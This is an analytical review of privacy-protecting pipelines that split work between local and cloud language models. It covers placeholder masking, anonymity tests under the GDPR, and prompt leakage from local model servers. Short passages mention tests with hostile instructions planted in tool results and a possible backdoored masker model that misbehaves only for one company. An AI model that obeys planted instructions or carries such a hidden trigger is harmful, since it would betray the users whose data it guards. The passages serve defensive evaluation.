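The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces the privacy risks of agents to four abilities: using tools, remembering past sessions, planning steps the user never sees, and exchanging messages with other agents. Each adds places where software reads, stores or sends private data.

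*PlanTwin* (2026) keeps the remote planner away from the real data altogether. The planner works from a sanitised model of the user's local environment, and local software carries out the plan. A gatekeeper program limits how much the device discloses and can ask a person to approve a step. PAAC instead lets the planner follow the real task step by step, with the private values masked.

### Planning with typed placeholders

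In Yuan and colleagues' main example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent, and wants to know how much will be left. PAAC would handle this as follows.

1. The local model finds the two private numbers, and the device replaces them with the placeholders BALANCE and RENT.
2. The remote model plans the call subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
3. The device puts the real numbers into the call and runs it, which gives $234.
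4. The local model checks the result and writes a short summary of it, with feedback for the planner.
5. The device masks the summary, including the new value of $234, and sends it to the remote model.
6. The two models repeat these steps until both consider the task finished, or for at most ten rounds. The local model then writes the answer using the real values.

Unlike PromptGraph's opaque [P1], these placeholders tell the planner which number to subtract from which.

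False numbers would also hide Alice's finances, but the planner could do the calculation with them itself. If it saw a balance of $1,500 and rent of $980, it could reply "$520", which the device couldn't turn back into $234. With placeholders, the planner has to leave the calculation to a tool.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Google's researchers also used. PAAC got 99.3% of answers right. A system that added noise to the numbers got 62% to 70% right when it ran every tool call twice, once with the false values and once with the real ones, but only 1% to 3% without the second run.

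The summaries in step 4 also limit the local model's work, since it reads only the latest result. The remote model keeps the whole history, but in masked form. Neither model can reliably judge alone whether the task is finished, so PAAC requires both to agree. This rule made little difference with the main planning method. Compared with letting the remote model decide, it raised average accuracy on airline tasks from 83.8% to 86.2% but lowered it on research questions from 53.8% to 47.5%, in what look like samples of 20 tasks.

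### A proposal from the model, a substitution by software

The local model proposes which spans to hide and drafts a masked version of the text, but ordinary software makes the actual replacements and later restores the real values. The software uses a table of placeholders and real values that Yuan and colleagues call the registry. When a tool returns a record with labelled fields, such as "phone", the software can use the label to mask the value without the model.

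*Less Is More* gives a practical reason for limiting a small model's role. The developer of a mobile word game first had the model produce a word, its category, a difficulty rating and five hints. The model got the number of letters wrong, and its output got worse after about three generations in one session. Within five days, the developer had cut the model's job to writing three short hints for words from a fixed list, with ready-made text in case it failed.

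PAAC's software tests each proposal by reversing it:

restore(masked text, proposed table) = original text

If the two sides match exactly, the software accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it discards the model's draft, keeps only the table entries whose values occur in the original, and does the masking itself. For example, the model might turn "Her rent is $1,000" into "Her rent is RENT_1" and record RENT_1 as "1,000". Restoring the text would lose the dollar sign, so the check fails. The software then keeps the entry and produces "Her rent is $RENT_1".

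This check protects the meaning of the text but not its privacy, because a text in which the model masks nothing is identical to the original and passes. In one test, the model had to hide every entity in a question about whether the bands Local H and For Against both came from the United States, but the question went out unchanged. The band names entered the registry only after the remote model had received them.

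Once a value is in the registry, the software masks it in every later round, even if the local model misses it. The software replaces longer values first, so "John Smith" does not become a placeholder followed by "Smith". Each value keeps the same placeholder throughout the task, so the planner can link steps that concern the same order.

The registry never deletes entries, so mistakes stay in it. In a question about how many bird species appeared on camera at once, the local model listed "bird", "species" and "on" as numbers. Masking such words protects nobody and makes later messages harder to follow. Yuan and colleagues accept this because the system can recover from hiding too much but cannot take back a value it has sent. In tests with hostile instructions planted in tool results, these safeguards kept the resulting leaks to 0.2% or less.

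### Random replacement in PRISM

Yuan and colleagues compared PAAC with PAPILLON and with PRISM, a system that Zhan, Shen and colleagues described in *PRISM* (2025). PRISM scores a prompt for risk, then sends it to the cloud unchanged, answers it on the device, or shares the work between the two. First-person words and people's names increase the protection, so "Tokyo" counts as private when a user mentions a solo trip there, but not when they ask which country it is in.

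When the models share the work, PRISM randomly changes both the type and the value of each sensitive entity. The remote model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and the local model completes it using the original. The chance that an entity keeps its true type is

e^ε₁ ÷ (e^ε₁ + K − 1)

K is the number of possible types, and ε₁ is the part of the total ε assigned to the type. The rest goes to the value.

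PRISM assigns more of ε to the type when an entity is more sensitive. A larger ε means less noise, so this hides the types of more sensitive entities less well, not better as Zhan and colleagues say. With ten types, a total ε of 4 and the simplest setting for the split, a name with a sensitivity of 0.9 keeps its type 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a nationality with a sensitivity of 0.3.

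Replacements of random types can also make a prompt absurd. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. PRISM changed the price to "admin@clinic.net" and the percentage to "PNC Bank". A local model that has the original prompt might still get something from an outline based on the altered one, but a planner can hardly work out which calculation to run.

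### Accuracy and leakage on three sets of tasks

The tests used Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the remote one. Yuan and colleagues ran all 50 Airline tasks and all 115 Retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They also ran 20 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require searching the web and reading files. They ran each task three times.

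They also defined four privacy levels. Each one hides everything in the level above it in the table, plus the items listed.

| Level | Airline and Retail | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| P1 | Internal records returned by tools | Users' files |
| P2 | Names, contact details, identity documents, payment details, order numbers, dates | Names, contact details, identity documents, dates, organisations, places, numbers |
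| P3 | Prices and products | Web addresses and search results |

Gemini 3 Flash judged accuracy by comparing each answer with a reference answer. To measure leakage, three cloud models listed the private values in the user's request, and software counted how many values on any list appeared word for word in the outgoing text.

The table gives the results at P2, with the two baselines at P0. All the systems used the same basic method of planning one step at a time. "Pattern masking" combines name recognition with fixed rules.

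| System | Airline: accuracy | Airline: leakage | Retail: accuracy | Retail: leakage | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone (local-only) | 49.3% | none | 37.7% | none | 5.0% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash, unprotected | 88.7% | all | 59.6% | all | 48.3% | all |
| Gemini 3 Flash, pattern masking | 64.0% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 21.8% | 36.7% | 16.8% |
| PAPILLON | 54.7% | 90.5% | 40.9% | 95.1% | 26.7% | 87.5% |
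| PRISM | 49.3% | 53.5% | 10.5% | 28.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% |
| PAAC | 64.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 5.6% | 23.3% | 20.2% |

On Airline, PAAC closed 15.4 points of the 39.4-point gap between the two baselines. PRISM did no better than the local model alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. Gemini with pattern masking was about as accurate as PAAC but leaked more than eight times as much.

PAAC's ten-point lead over PAPILLON on Airline is five tasks out of 50. Yuan and colleagues tested statistical significance only at P3, apparently using a version of PAAC that plans several steps in parallel. PAAC's two-point lead over PAPILLON at P3 could easily be chance, but the difference in leakage was far too large to be chance.

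Protection greatly reduced the success rate. PAAC solved 84.7% of the Airline tasks with nothing hidden, 20 points more than at P2. Hiding values also sometimes changed which tool the planner used first. Two unprotected runs began with the same tool 96% of the time, compared with 86% for an unprotected run and a P2 run. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, under airline and shop rules, the choice of tool depends closely on particular values. For example, a planner that sees only DATE_1 cannot tell whether a flight has already left.

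On Retail, PAAC at P2 beat unprotected Gemini, even though Gemini had more information. Much of the gain came from having two models. PAAC with nothing hidden scored 89.8%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the local model checking and summarising each result. Gemini alone solved 82.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, so it could often do the work but not consistently. Masking lowered PAAC's score about as much on Retail as on Airline.

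A separate Retail test at P3 isolates the effect of the sanitiser. The parallel version of PAAC solved 57.9% of tasks and leaked 16.9% of the private values with its own sanitiser. When pattern masking replaced that sanitiser, PAAC solved 35.1% and leaked 51.5%.

On GAIA, the standard version of PAAC was less accurate than pattern masking and leaked slightly more. The parallel version was much more accurate, at 58.3%, though its leakage was 29.3%. These figures are rough because each GAIA task is worth five percentage points.

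At P3, PAAC's leakage rose to 15.7% on Airline and 16.2% on Retail. Accuracy barely changed on Airline (64.0%) but fell to 58.5% on Retail. The added categories include flight numbers, airport codes and product names, which are harder to detect with fixed rules. Many of these are public information, so the higher figure does not mean that nearly three times as much personal data leaked.

### Why PAPILLON leaked 90%

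PAPILLON leaked 7.5% of private details in its original test, compared with 90.5% here. One difference is that the 7.5% came from a local Llama 3.1 8B with instructions tuned for it, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B. But even the 1-billion-parameter Llama in the original tests leaked only 39.3%, so model size probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

The tasks probably matter more. Leaving out private details can work for a cover letter, but an airline agent cannot look up a booking without its reservation number. PAPILLON has no placeholder to send instead. When it removed the numbers from the house problem, it replaced both the price and the repair bill with "a certain amount", so the planner could not refer to them separately. On a puzzle about family relationships, it removed nothing and sent all the names.

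PAPILLON was also not built to call tools. Yuan and colleagues extended it to call them in a loop, and the results depend partly on how well they did this. When there were no private values to hide, their version solved 56.0% of the Airline tasks, while Gemini alone solved 88.7%. The rewriting or the adaptation therefore lowered the success rate by about 33 percentage points.

Finally, the two studies counted leaks differently. Siyan and colleagues' queries had about three listed details each. An Airline request includes the customer's full record, and a value counted as private if any of three models listed it. The 90.5% leak rate is good evidence that this version of PAPILLON is unsuitable for agents, but it doesn't mean the original leaks nine in ten details from an ordinary request for an email.

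### Finding values matters more than replacing them

Preempt's proof does not cover values that its detector misses, and Yuan and colleagues point out that every sanitiser has the same limit. If the detector has 90% recall, at least a tenth of the private values will leak on average, however well the system hides the rest.

PAAC demonstrates this with CLUTRR, a set of family puzzles. Pattern masking leaked 39.4% of the names because its name recogniser missed them. Replacing the masks with random noise left leakage at 40% to 41%, whether ε was 0.5 or 8. PAAC's local model found every name.

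On 1,000 texts from AI4Privacy, PAAC leaked 9.7% of the personal details, compared with 21.1% for the best combination of name recognition and hand-written rules. The researchers also had three frontier models read the privacy policy and five sample texts, then write detection rules. Together, those rules leaked 13.3%, a respectable result given that they needed no language model on the device. The rules were crude, though. GPT-5's set found names mainly by masking runs of capitalised words, and 80% of the "names" it masked were not names.

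When the policy covered every noun in TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, PAAC's sanitiser leaked 42.0% of them, against 6.3% for pattern masking. Few people would want such a policy, but the result suggests that a 4-billion-parameter model misses a larger share of words when it has many to mark.

PAAC had similar accuracy with other local models. In a small Airline test, Qwen2.5-7B matched Qwen3-4B at 83.8%, averaged across the privacy levels, and two other models scored 76.2% and 79.3%. These comparisons did not include leakage, which varied widely between local models in PAPILLON's original tests.

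The main tests ran the local model on a data-centre graphics card. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, a compressed version of the model used 7.5 GB of memory and added about 47 seconds to an Airline task. Masking the first request took 29.6 of those seconds, because the model had to write out nearly the whole customer record again with placeholders. The delay on a GAIA task was about as long, but it was spread over nine shorter calls. Such a delay might be acceptable for rebooking a flight in the background, but not for a quick question.

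### Values and clues outside the leakage count

The leakage figures cover only values in the user's request. If a tool returned Joan's salary and the local model passed it to the cloud model in a summary, the leak would not count. The main privacy results therefore largely omit private values returned by tools, which are what make agents harder to protect. At P1, which concerns internal records and files, Yuan and colleagues treat leakage as zero by construction. Airline is a partial exception, because its requests already contain the customer's record.

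A value also counts as leaked only if it appears word for word. A summary that described Alice's balance as "a little over twelve hundred dollars" would not count. The local model writes a new summary after each step, and each one could reveal a value in different words.

Placeholders reveal information too. BALANCE and RENT show the provider that the request concerns someone's ability to pay their rent. If the user added health to PAAC's list of categories, CONDITION_1 would hide Joan's multiple sclerosis but reveal that she had a medical condition. Yuan and colleagues do not include these types in what PAAC protects, because the planner needs them.

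The surrounding text may also reveal a hidden value. In a trivia question about a 19th-century author who wrote about a mansion with seven gables, PAAC masked only the century. The planner immediately named Nathaniel Hawthorne and gave the year of the novel. In a direct test, Gemini 3 Flash recovered at most 0.7% of the hidden values from maths problems, family puzzles and general-knowledge questions. Most of these questions offer few clues to those values, but a long exchange about a customer's travel plans could offer many.

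Masking does not hide private values from the tools. The device has to give the payroll system Joan's name, and if the agent searches the web for a hidden term, the search company receives it. Yuan and colleagues point out that each tool gets only the values for one call, without the rest of the conversation. That helps, but a search for Joan's illness would still reveal it to the search company, which may be no more trustworthy than the remote model's provider.

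Hiding values also prevents the remote model from using facts about them that it learned in training. PAAC turned a question about which US state grows the most peaches into "What ENTITY_NOUN_1 produces the most ENTITY_NOUN_2?" The remote model could probably have answered the original question from memory, but it had to plan a web search instead. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious limitation for tasks such as planning a trip. If the device hides the destination and has no tools for maps, flights or web searches, the remote model cannot suggest anything specific to the place.

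## A test modelled on data protection law: can the person still be identified?

Hiding every name and number in a prompt doesn't help much if the remaining details fit only one person. European data protection law covers information about anyone who can be identified, whether or not the text names them. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) turns that legal idea into instructions for a language model. Its privacy gateway would run on a machine the user trusts and rewrite each prompt until an outsider could no longer tell whom it describes.

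### The motivated intruder

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in Article 4. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories such as health, religion and political opinions. Grötzner and Tippe turned both articles into a codebook of written rules, with examples of what does and doesn't count. They added trade secrets, as German law defines them.

The study used the motivated intruder test from the UK's data protection regulator to decide whether someone is identifiable. The intruder is a determined and competent outsider, such as a journalist, who can search the web, professional networking sites, thesis titles and company registers, but has no access to police files, personnel records or medical records. The model judges whether an intruder who combined the details in the prompt and searched for them would be reasonably likely to single someone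 out. Nobody runs a real search, so the result depends on what the model learned in training.

### Semantic k-anonymity

In a database, k-anonymity means that at least k records share the same identifying details, so an outsider can't tell which record belongs to whom. A prompt has no table of records to count, so Grötzner and Tippe have the model estimate k, the number of real people who would fit the description, and require it to be at least 5. French statisticians use the same threshold for social and employment data.

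Suppose a prompt says that the piano tuner in Sandmouth, an invented seaside town, has multiple sclerosis. The counts below are also invented.

| Description | People who fit (k) |
|---|---|
| Lives in Sandmouth | 13,000 |
| Lives in Sandmouth and has multiple sclerosis | 25 |
| Tunes pianos in Sandmouth | 3 |
| Tunes pianos in Sandmouth and has multiple sclerosis | 1 |
| Is self-employed in the county and has multiple sclerosis | 200 |

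The intruder could find the three tuners online, and a fundraising page might reveal which one is ill. Changing "piano tuner in Sandmouth" to "self-employed person in the county" raises k from 1 to 200. The prompt can still mention the illness, which the remote model may need to answer well, because Grötzner and Tippe accept revealing a condition as long as the intruder can't link it to a person.

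The gateway first removes sensitive details that the task doesn't need. It then replaces names and confidential terms with fictional ones, makes other details vaguer, and blanks out text only as a last resort. Finally, it checks the whole prompt again for combinations of details that could identify someone. The instructions forbid keeping a record of which replacement stands for which original, so it is unclear how the device would restore the real names, although the paper's diagram includes an answer with them restored.

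The estimate of k also depends on who is looking. The codebook assumes an intruder who has only public sources. Several people who run payroll offices in Leeds may have multiple sclerosis, so a public search might not single out Joan Pickering. But if the sender's account uses a work email address, the provider knows which company's Leeds office to look at, and k is probably 1.

### A cloud model in the local role

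Grötzner and Tippe first tried three Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, compressed to run on a gaming graphics card. They report an agreement score of about 0, the level expected by chance, for spotting health and other Article 9 information that was only implied. They then replaced the local model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google cloud model. All the results below come from Gemini, so they show how well the rules work with a very capable model rather than a small one.

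The small models had no training for the task and came from one family released in 2025, so their failure does not rule out a small local gateway. Grötzner and Tippe suggest training one on Gemini's reasoning. This could work, since in the PrivMeSA tests a trained 12-billion-parameter model stopped an attacker from narrowing down patients.

Grötzner and Tippe claim in their abstract that protection improves with the amount of reasoning, with a correlation of 0.985. In their results section, that figure is the correlation between the length of the reasoning and the time it took, which is expected because a model that writes one token at a time takes longer to write more. They report no test that varied the amount of reasoning and measured the effect on privacy. The gateway took 14 seconds per prompt on average, and up to 48.

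### The prompts and the automated rater

The corpus has 227 prompts. 150 came from public collections of questions and chatbot requests. Gemini generated another 50 with invented personal data, and the researchers and volunteers prepared 27 hard ones, such as requests for career advice with a detailed biography. Grötzner and Tippe used 100 of the public and Gemini prompts to develop the codebook and kept the other 127 for testing.

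They also excluded any public prompts with real identifiers. The 75 public prompts in the test set contained just one sensitive item, so almost all the evidence on privacy comes from 52 prompts made for the study.

Gemini also judged whether an edited prompt still contained sensitive information. It rated each prompt five times, and the majority rating counted. All five ratings agreed about 95% of the time, but a model can be consistently wrong, so a human expert also labelled the test prompts. The table shows how closely Gemini and the expert agreed on the original prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

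| Type of information | Present at all | Revealed by context |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data (Article 4) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Special categories (Article 9) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trade secrets and similar | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Gemini and the expert almost always agreed on whether a prompt contained sensitive information. They agreed less on whether context revealed it, which is the judgement the gateway depends on. A second expert reviewed 47 conflicting labels and attributed 42 to overlapping categories or labelling mistakes. Of the other five, the second expert agreed with Gemini on three and with the first expert on two. The rater is probably too lenient because, under the codebook, it must assume that nobody is identifiable when the evidence is unclear.

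### What the gateway removed and what it cost

The next table compares the gateway with Presidio.

| Information | Cases | Removed by gateway | Removed by Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, stated | 38 | 100% | 52.6% |
| Personal data, from context | 25 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Special categories, stated | 11 | 100% | 61.4% |
| Special categories, from context | 10 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| Trade secrets, stated | 39 | 97.6% | 28.8% |
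| Trade secrets, from context | 13 | 89.9% | 3.1% |

The gateway did far better on every row, but the samples are small. The paper's main claim, that the gateway neutralises 90% of contextual trade secrets, rests on 13 cases. Presidio's 3.1% also conflicts with the paper's own breakdown by prompt type, which implies about 11%. Presidio was easy to beat in this test because its standard recognisers don't cover project names or business plans. Grötzner and Tippe did not test PAPILLON or any other rewriter that uses a language model.

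Some successes are also debatable. Gemini inferred from the rest of the prompt what the project "OnionAnatomy" was about and replaced its name with "DarknetMediaAnalysis", which describes the project more plainly than the real name did.

After sanitising, 18% of the personal data revealed by context remained in the hard prompts. Two experts examined three of these failures, all requests for career advice. One request described a PhD student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication record. The experts could not agree whether that description fitted one person or more than five. If people can't estimate how many individuals such a prompt could describe, a model's estimate deserves little confidence either.

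Human coders compared the remote model's answers to the original and edited prompts to measure how much the editing worsened them. A loss is severe if the answer to the edited prompt failed, for example by becoming generic, and moderate if it was less precise.

| Test prompts | Gateway: severe | Gateway: moderate | Presidio: severe | Presidio: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 public | 16.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
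| 25 synthetic | 28.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| 27 hard | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| All 127 | 18.1% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

The gateway's best result is on the hard prompts, where it spoiled 4 answers, compared with Presidio's 11. The result on the public prompts is more worrying, because 12 of the 75 answers were severely worse even though the prompts contained almost nothing that needed hiding. Some of that may be ordinary variation between answers. The researchers do not report comparing two answers to the same unedited prompt, which would have shown how much.

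In one synthetic prompt, a user could not activate "PhotoMaster Pro X" and quoted an error code. The gateway changed the product's name but kept the code, so the code no longer meant anything. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and useful answers are mutually exclusive in such technical cases. This example doesn't prove that, because the gateway had already removed the licence key, and the name of a product with many customers would rarely identify one of them.

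### Personal data for the sender, and perhaps for the provider

Passing this test would not make a prompt anonymous in law. The GDPR sets no minimum k. Anonymity depends on whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the answer can differ between the sender and the provider.

The main authority on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's September 2025 decision in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. This is pseudonymisation, in which the information needed to identify people is kept separately. Some commenters complained that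 the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection law, which courts interpret in line with the GDPR.

The comments were still personal data for the SRB, because it could link them to the people who wrote them. An employer that sanitises a prompt about Joan is in the same position as long as it has the original or a restoration table. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but an employer has to comply however well it edits the prompt.

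In a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court explained that the SRB had to tell people about recipients when it collected their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, an employer that plans to send sanitised staff data to an AI provider would probably have to say so in its privacy notice.

For Deloitte, the same comments might not be personal data, but only if it can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by checking the comments against other information. Identification doesn't count as reasonably likely if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

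A chatbot provider will find these conditions harder to meet. The SRB had merged duplicate comments, so Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made a comment. A chatbot account often includes the user's name, so a sanitised prompt sent from it is very likely still personal data about the user. It may also be personal data about Joan, depending on what it still reveals and what else the provider can look up. An employer could make prompts harder to link to individual users by sending all its staff's prompts through one company account, though that would protect Joan less.

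The answer can also change if the provider passes the prompt on. The Court held that pseudonymised data should count as personal in a later transfer if the new recipient may have reasonable means of identifying the person. A recipient with a directory of the Leeds office could have such means.

### Guidance and the proposed new definition

In January 2025, before the SRB ruling, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). The EDPB has since gathered views on what the ruling changes but has not yet given a definitive answer, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

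In July 2026, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accepted that data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. The guidelines are open for comment until 30 October and are due to replace a 2014 opinion that Grötzner and Tippe relied on. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, notes that better AI may make people easier to identify, so organisations should reassess anonymised data from time to time. This is sensible for a dataset on an organisation's own server, but a user can't recall a prompt after sending it.

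In a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it. In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. (The EDPS is the supervisor that brought the SRB appeal.) A compromise text circulated among the member states on 21 May dropped the change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz reported that talks on the package were still under way in July.

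Dropping the proposal would not undo the SRB ruling. In comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition as the Court has most recently interpreted it.

### Does sanitising give a misplaced sense of safety?

Ganesh and colleagues argue that sanitisers can mislead their users. They reviewed 31 papers on prompt privacy and found that over three quarters proposed methods meant for any use of a chatbot, and more than half did not discuss the limits of their protection. They warn that users who trust such a tool may reveal things they would otherwise keep private.

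Ganesh and colleagues illustrate the problem with three invented users, and consider sanitising unsuitable for two of them. Avery wants a marathon training plan but no targeted adverts, and a sanitised prompt could still expose Avery's interests. Sasha summarises confidential documents at work, and sanitised versions could still expose company data. Sanitising may work well for Tao, who wants help with the English in casual emails.

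Ganesh and colleagues also consider the objection that imperfect protection is better than none, and answer that it may not be if it makes people complacent. If a tool removes a share r of private details, users would have to reveal 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as many for the provider to receive as many as before. That is ten times as many for a tool that removes 90%, but only 1.7 times as many for one that removes 40%. Ganesh and colleagues do not measure how much more people disclose. The calculation also treats all details alike, whereas one diagnosis could matter more than nine phone numbers.

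The best reply to the critique is that reducing exposure has value even without anonymity. If Joan's name never reaches the provider, a hacker or curious employee who searches the logs for her name will not find the letter, even if a determined reader could work out whom it describes. Joan benefits even though she had no say in the tool. In the SRB case, the Court similarly described pseudonymisation as a way to reduce the risk of linking data to people.

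This reply justifies using a sanitiser, but not selling one as a "privacy firewall", a phrase Ganesh and colleagues quote from one product. They want research on general tools to continue, but they also want developers to state the limits clearly and test each tool in the setting where people will use it. For Sasha's documents, that could well mean not using a sanitiser.

### Many prompts from one user

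Grötzner and Tippe tested only single prompts, so their results don't measure what a provider could learn by linking them. Suppose someone in a city of a million people uses an account with no real name attached. Over a month, three prompts each reveal something true of one resident in 100. Each prompt fits 10,000 people, far above the threshold of 5. If the three facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all of them is

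1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The PrivMeSA tests measured linkage across hospital visits by the same patient, and Google's mapping test matched single queries to their originals. None of the sanitiser evaluations described so far followed one person's everyday chatbot prompts over weeks or months, which is what a provider's logs contain.

Writing style could also link prompts, even from separate accounts, and Grötzner and Tippe acknowledge that their gateway does nothing about it. They suggest confusing the provider by sending decoy prompts when the user is idle, but did not test this. A more direct defence would be to keep a record of everything sent and estimate k for the whole record. Each new true fact can only lower k or leave it unchanged, so a gateway that enforced the threshold this way would become stricter the longer someone used it.

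## Prompts recovered from local model servers: what the pipeline has to trust

A record of everything a user has sent would itself be sensitive, and it would be stored on the same device as the original prompts. Every pipeline described so far relies on that device, or on a trusted server, to keep the originals private. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026), Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama tested how well popular software for running models locally keeps prompts private.

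The study covered llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. llama.cpp is an open-source engine that runs a model and can act as a small server that receives prompts from other programs. LM Studio and Ollama run models with the same engine but are easier to use.

### Twelve sessions on one server

Ibrahim and colleagues put a random code in each prompt, waited for the answer, and then searched the llama.cpp server's memory for the code. A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies. After 12 consecutive sessions without a server restart, they could still recover prompt text from 11.

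They call each session a "tenant", which usually means one of several customers who share a server. In this test the tenants took turns, and the result would have been the same if one person had typed all 12 prompts.

The server copies a prompt during ordinary processing, as it unpacks the request, adds the model's formatting and prepares the text. When it finishes with a copy, it marks that memory as free, but the text stays there until something else overwrites it. Running part of the model on a graphics card did not help, because the copying happens in the computer's main memory.

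Ibrahim and colleagues also wrote a patch that erases some of these copies.

| After 12 sessions | Original software | Patched software |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with recoverable text | 11 | 11 |
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Memory holding them | 10.8 MB | 3.4 MB |

The patch removed 29% of the copies, but the unchanged figure of 11 matters more because one surviving copy is enough to expose a prompt. The difficulty is finding every place where the software has left a copy. Speed was not the obstacle, since erasing the model's working memory changed response times by less than 0.6%.

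### From a shared server to a laptop

The finding applies to a laptop with one user, where the 12 sessions could be one person's prompts from the same morning. The risk there depends on who can read the server's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues assume that the attacker is another program running under the same user account. They used Ubuntu Linux, which by default stops an ordinary program from reading the memory of a program it did not start, so the attacker would first have to bypass that restriction.

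A program with that much access could often read the user's documents and emails anyway. Leftover memory matters most when a prompt contains something the user never saved or has since deleted. Closing the server after use is a sensible precaution, since the researchers found no codes in the memory areas they examined after shutdown. But a sanitiser that checks every prompt would probably keep the server running all day.

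The results for shared servers are more worrying. With a feature for saving conversations turned on, one client with a valid key could load another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other client's secret. Response times also revealed whether the server had already processed text with a particular beginning. If an employer ran one sanitiser for all its staff on such a server, a colleague might learn about Joan Pickering's illness.

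### Assumption 1: the device is not compromised

Malware that records what a user types gets the prompt before any sanitiser can edit it. None of the sanitiser evaluations described so far included an infected device.

Even without malware, a local model may not be private, because its owner can also expose it to the internet. Using data from an internet search engine, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach over the public internet on 4 July 2026. They did not try to read prompts from these servers, and some owners may have opened theirs on purpose.

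### Assumption 2: the model and its software are what they claim to be

Ibrahim and colleagues fed damaged model files to llama.cpp in more than 12 million automated tests over 24 hours. The software never crashed or loaded a damaged file. This is reassuring about llama.cpp, but the researchers also cite several vulnerabilities reported in 2026, including one that let a malicious model file run code on servers using SGLang, a different program.

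A valid file can still contain a masker that someone trained to work normally except when a prompt mentions a certain company. Users would have little chance of noticing, and none of the evaluations described so far tested for this. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly.

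### Assumption 3: logs and caches are protected

By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where Ibrahim and colleagues could still find them days later. After they turned off one setting and restarted the program, they found no prompts in the files they checked. They found none in Ollama's files either, and Ollama made no attempt to contact an outside server in 205 sessions.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested earlier versions on Windows and Linux by running ten prompts and then searching the disk.

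| How the user ran the model | What Murtuza recovered |
|---|---|
| LM Studio's chat window | All ten prompts and their answers |
| Ollama, typed at the command line | All ten prompts, without answers |
| llama.cpp in interactive mode | Nothing from the disk |

A sanitiser would normally be a separate program that sends prompts to the model. Ollama's history file did not include prompts sent this way. According to Murtuza, however, LM Studio kept a separate history of such requests, as well as text extracted from attached documents, which can remain after the documents are gone. The request history is in a binary format, so a search for exact text, such as the one Ibrahim and colleagues ran, could miss prompts stored there.

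Disk encryption protects these files from a thief who steals a switched-off laptop, but not from a program that runs while the user is logged in. The sanitiser's own files need the same protection, because PromptGraph's table and PAAC's registry list each placeholder beside its real value. Anyone who obtained either list along with the provider's logs could undo the masking.

### Assumption 4: the provider sees only the text and does not draw out more

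Editing a prompt changes its words, but someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can see the size and timing of the messages exchanged even when they are encrypted.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models, along with the traffic of several thousand teams of agents. They trained software to classify each recording using only the size, direction and timing of the data packets.

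| What the software had to identify | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models answered | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing | 85–86% | 10% |

The abstract gives higher figures than these detailed results for all three rows (97.7%, 76.7% and 90.7%). The 67.4% was measured from the replies alone, on prompts that the software had not seen in training. A sanitiser is unlikely to hide this signal, because a sanitised request for code still gets a reply that looks like code.

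Rewording prompts may make the model harder to identify. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, the software identified the model 69.5% of the time instead of 93.2%. An observer who trained the software on reworded prompts might do better, and the researchers do not report how rewording affected the identification of prompt types. They suggest padding the packets or sending the reply in batches, which would use more bandwidth or add delay, but they did not test either.

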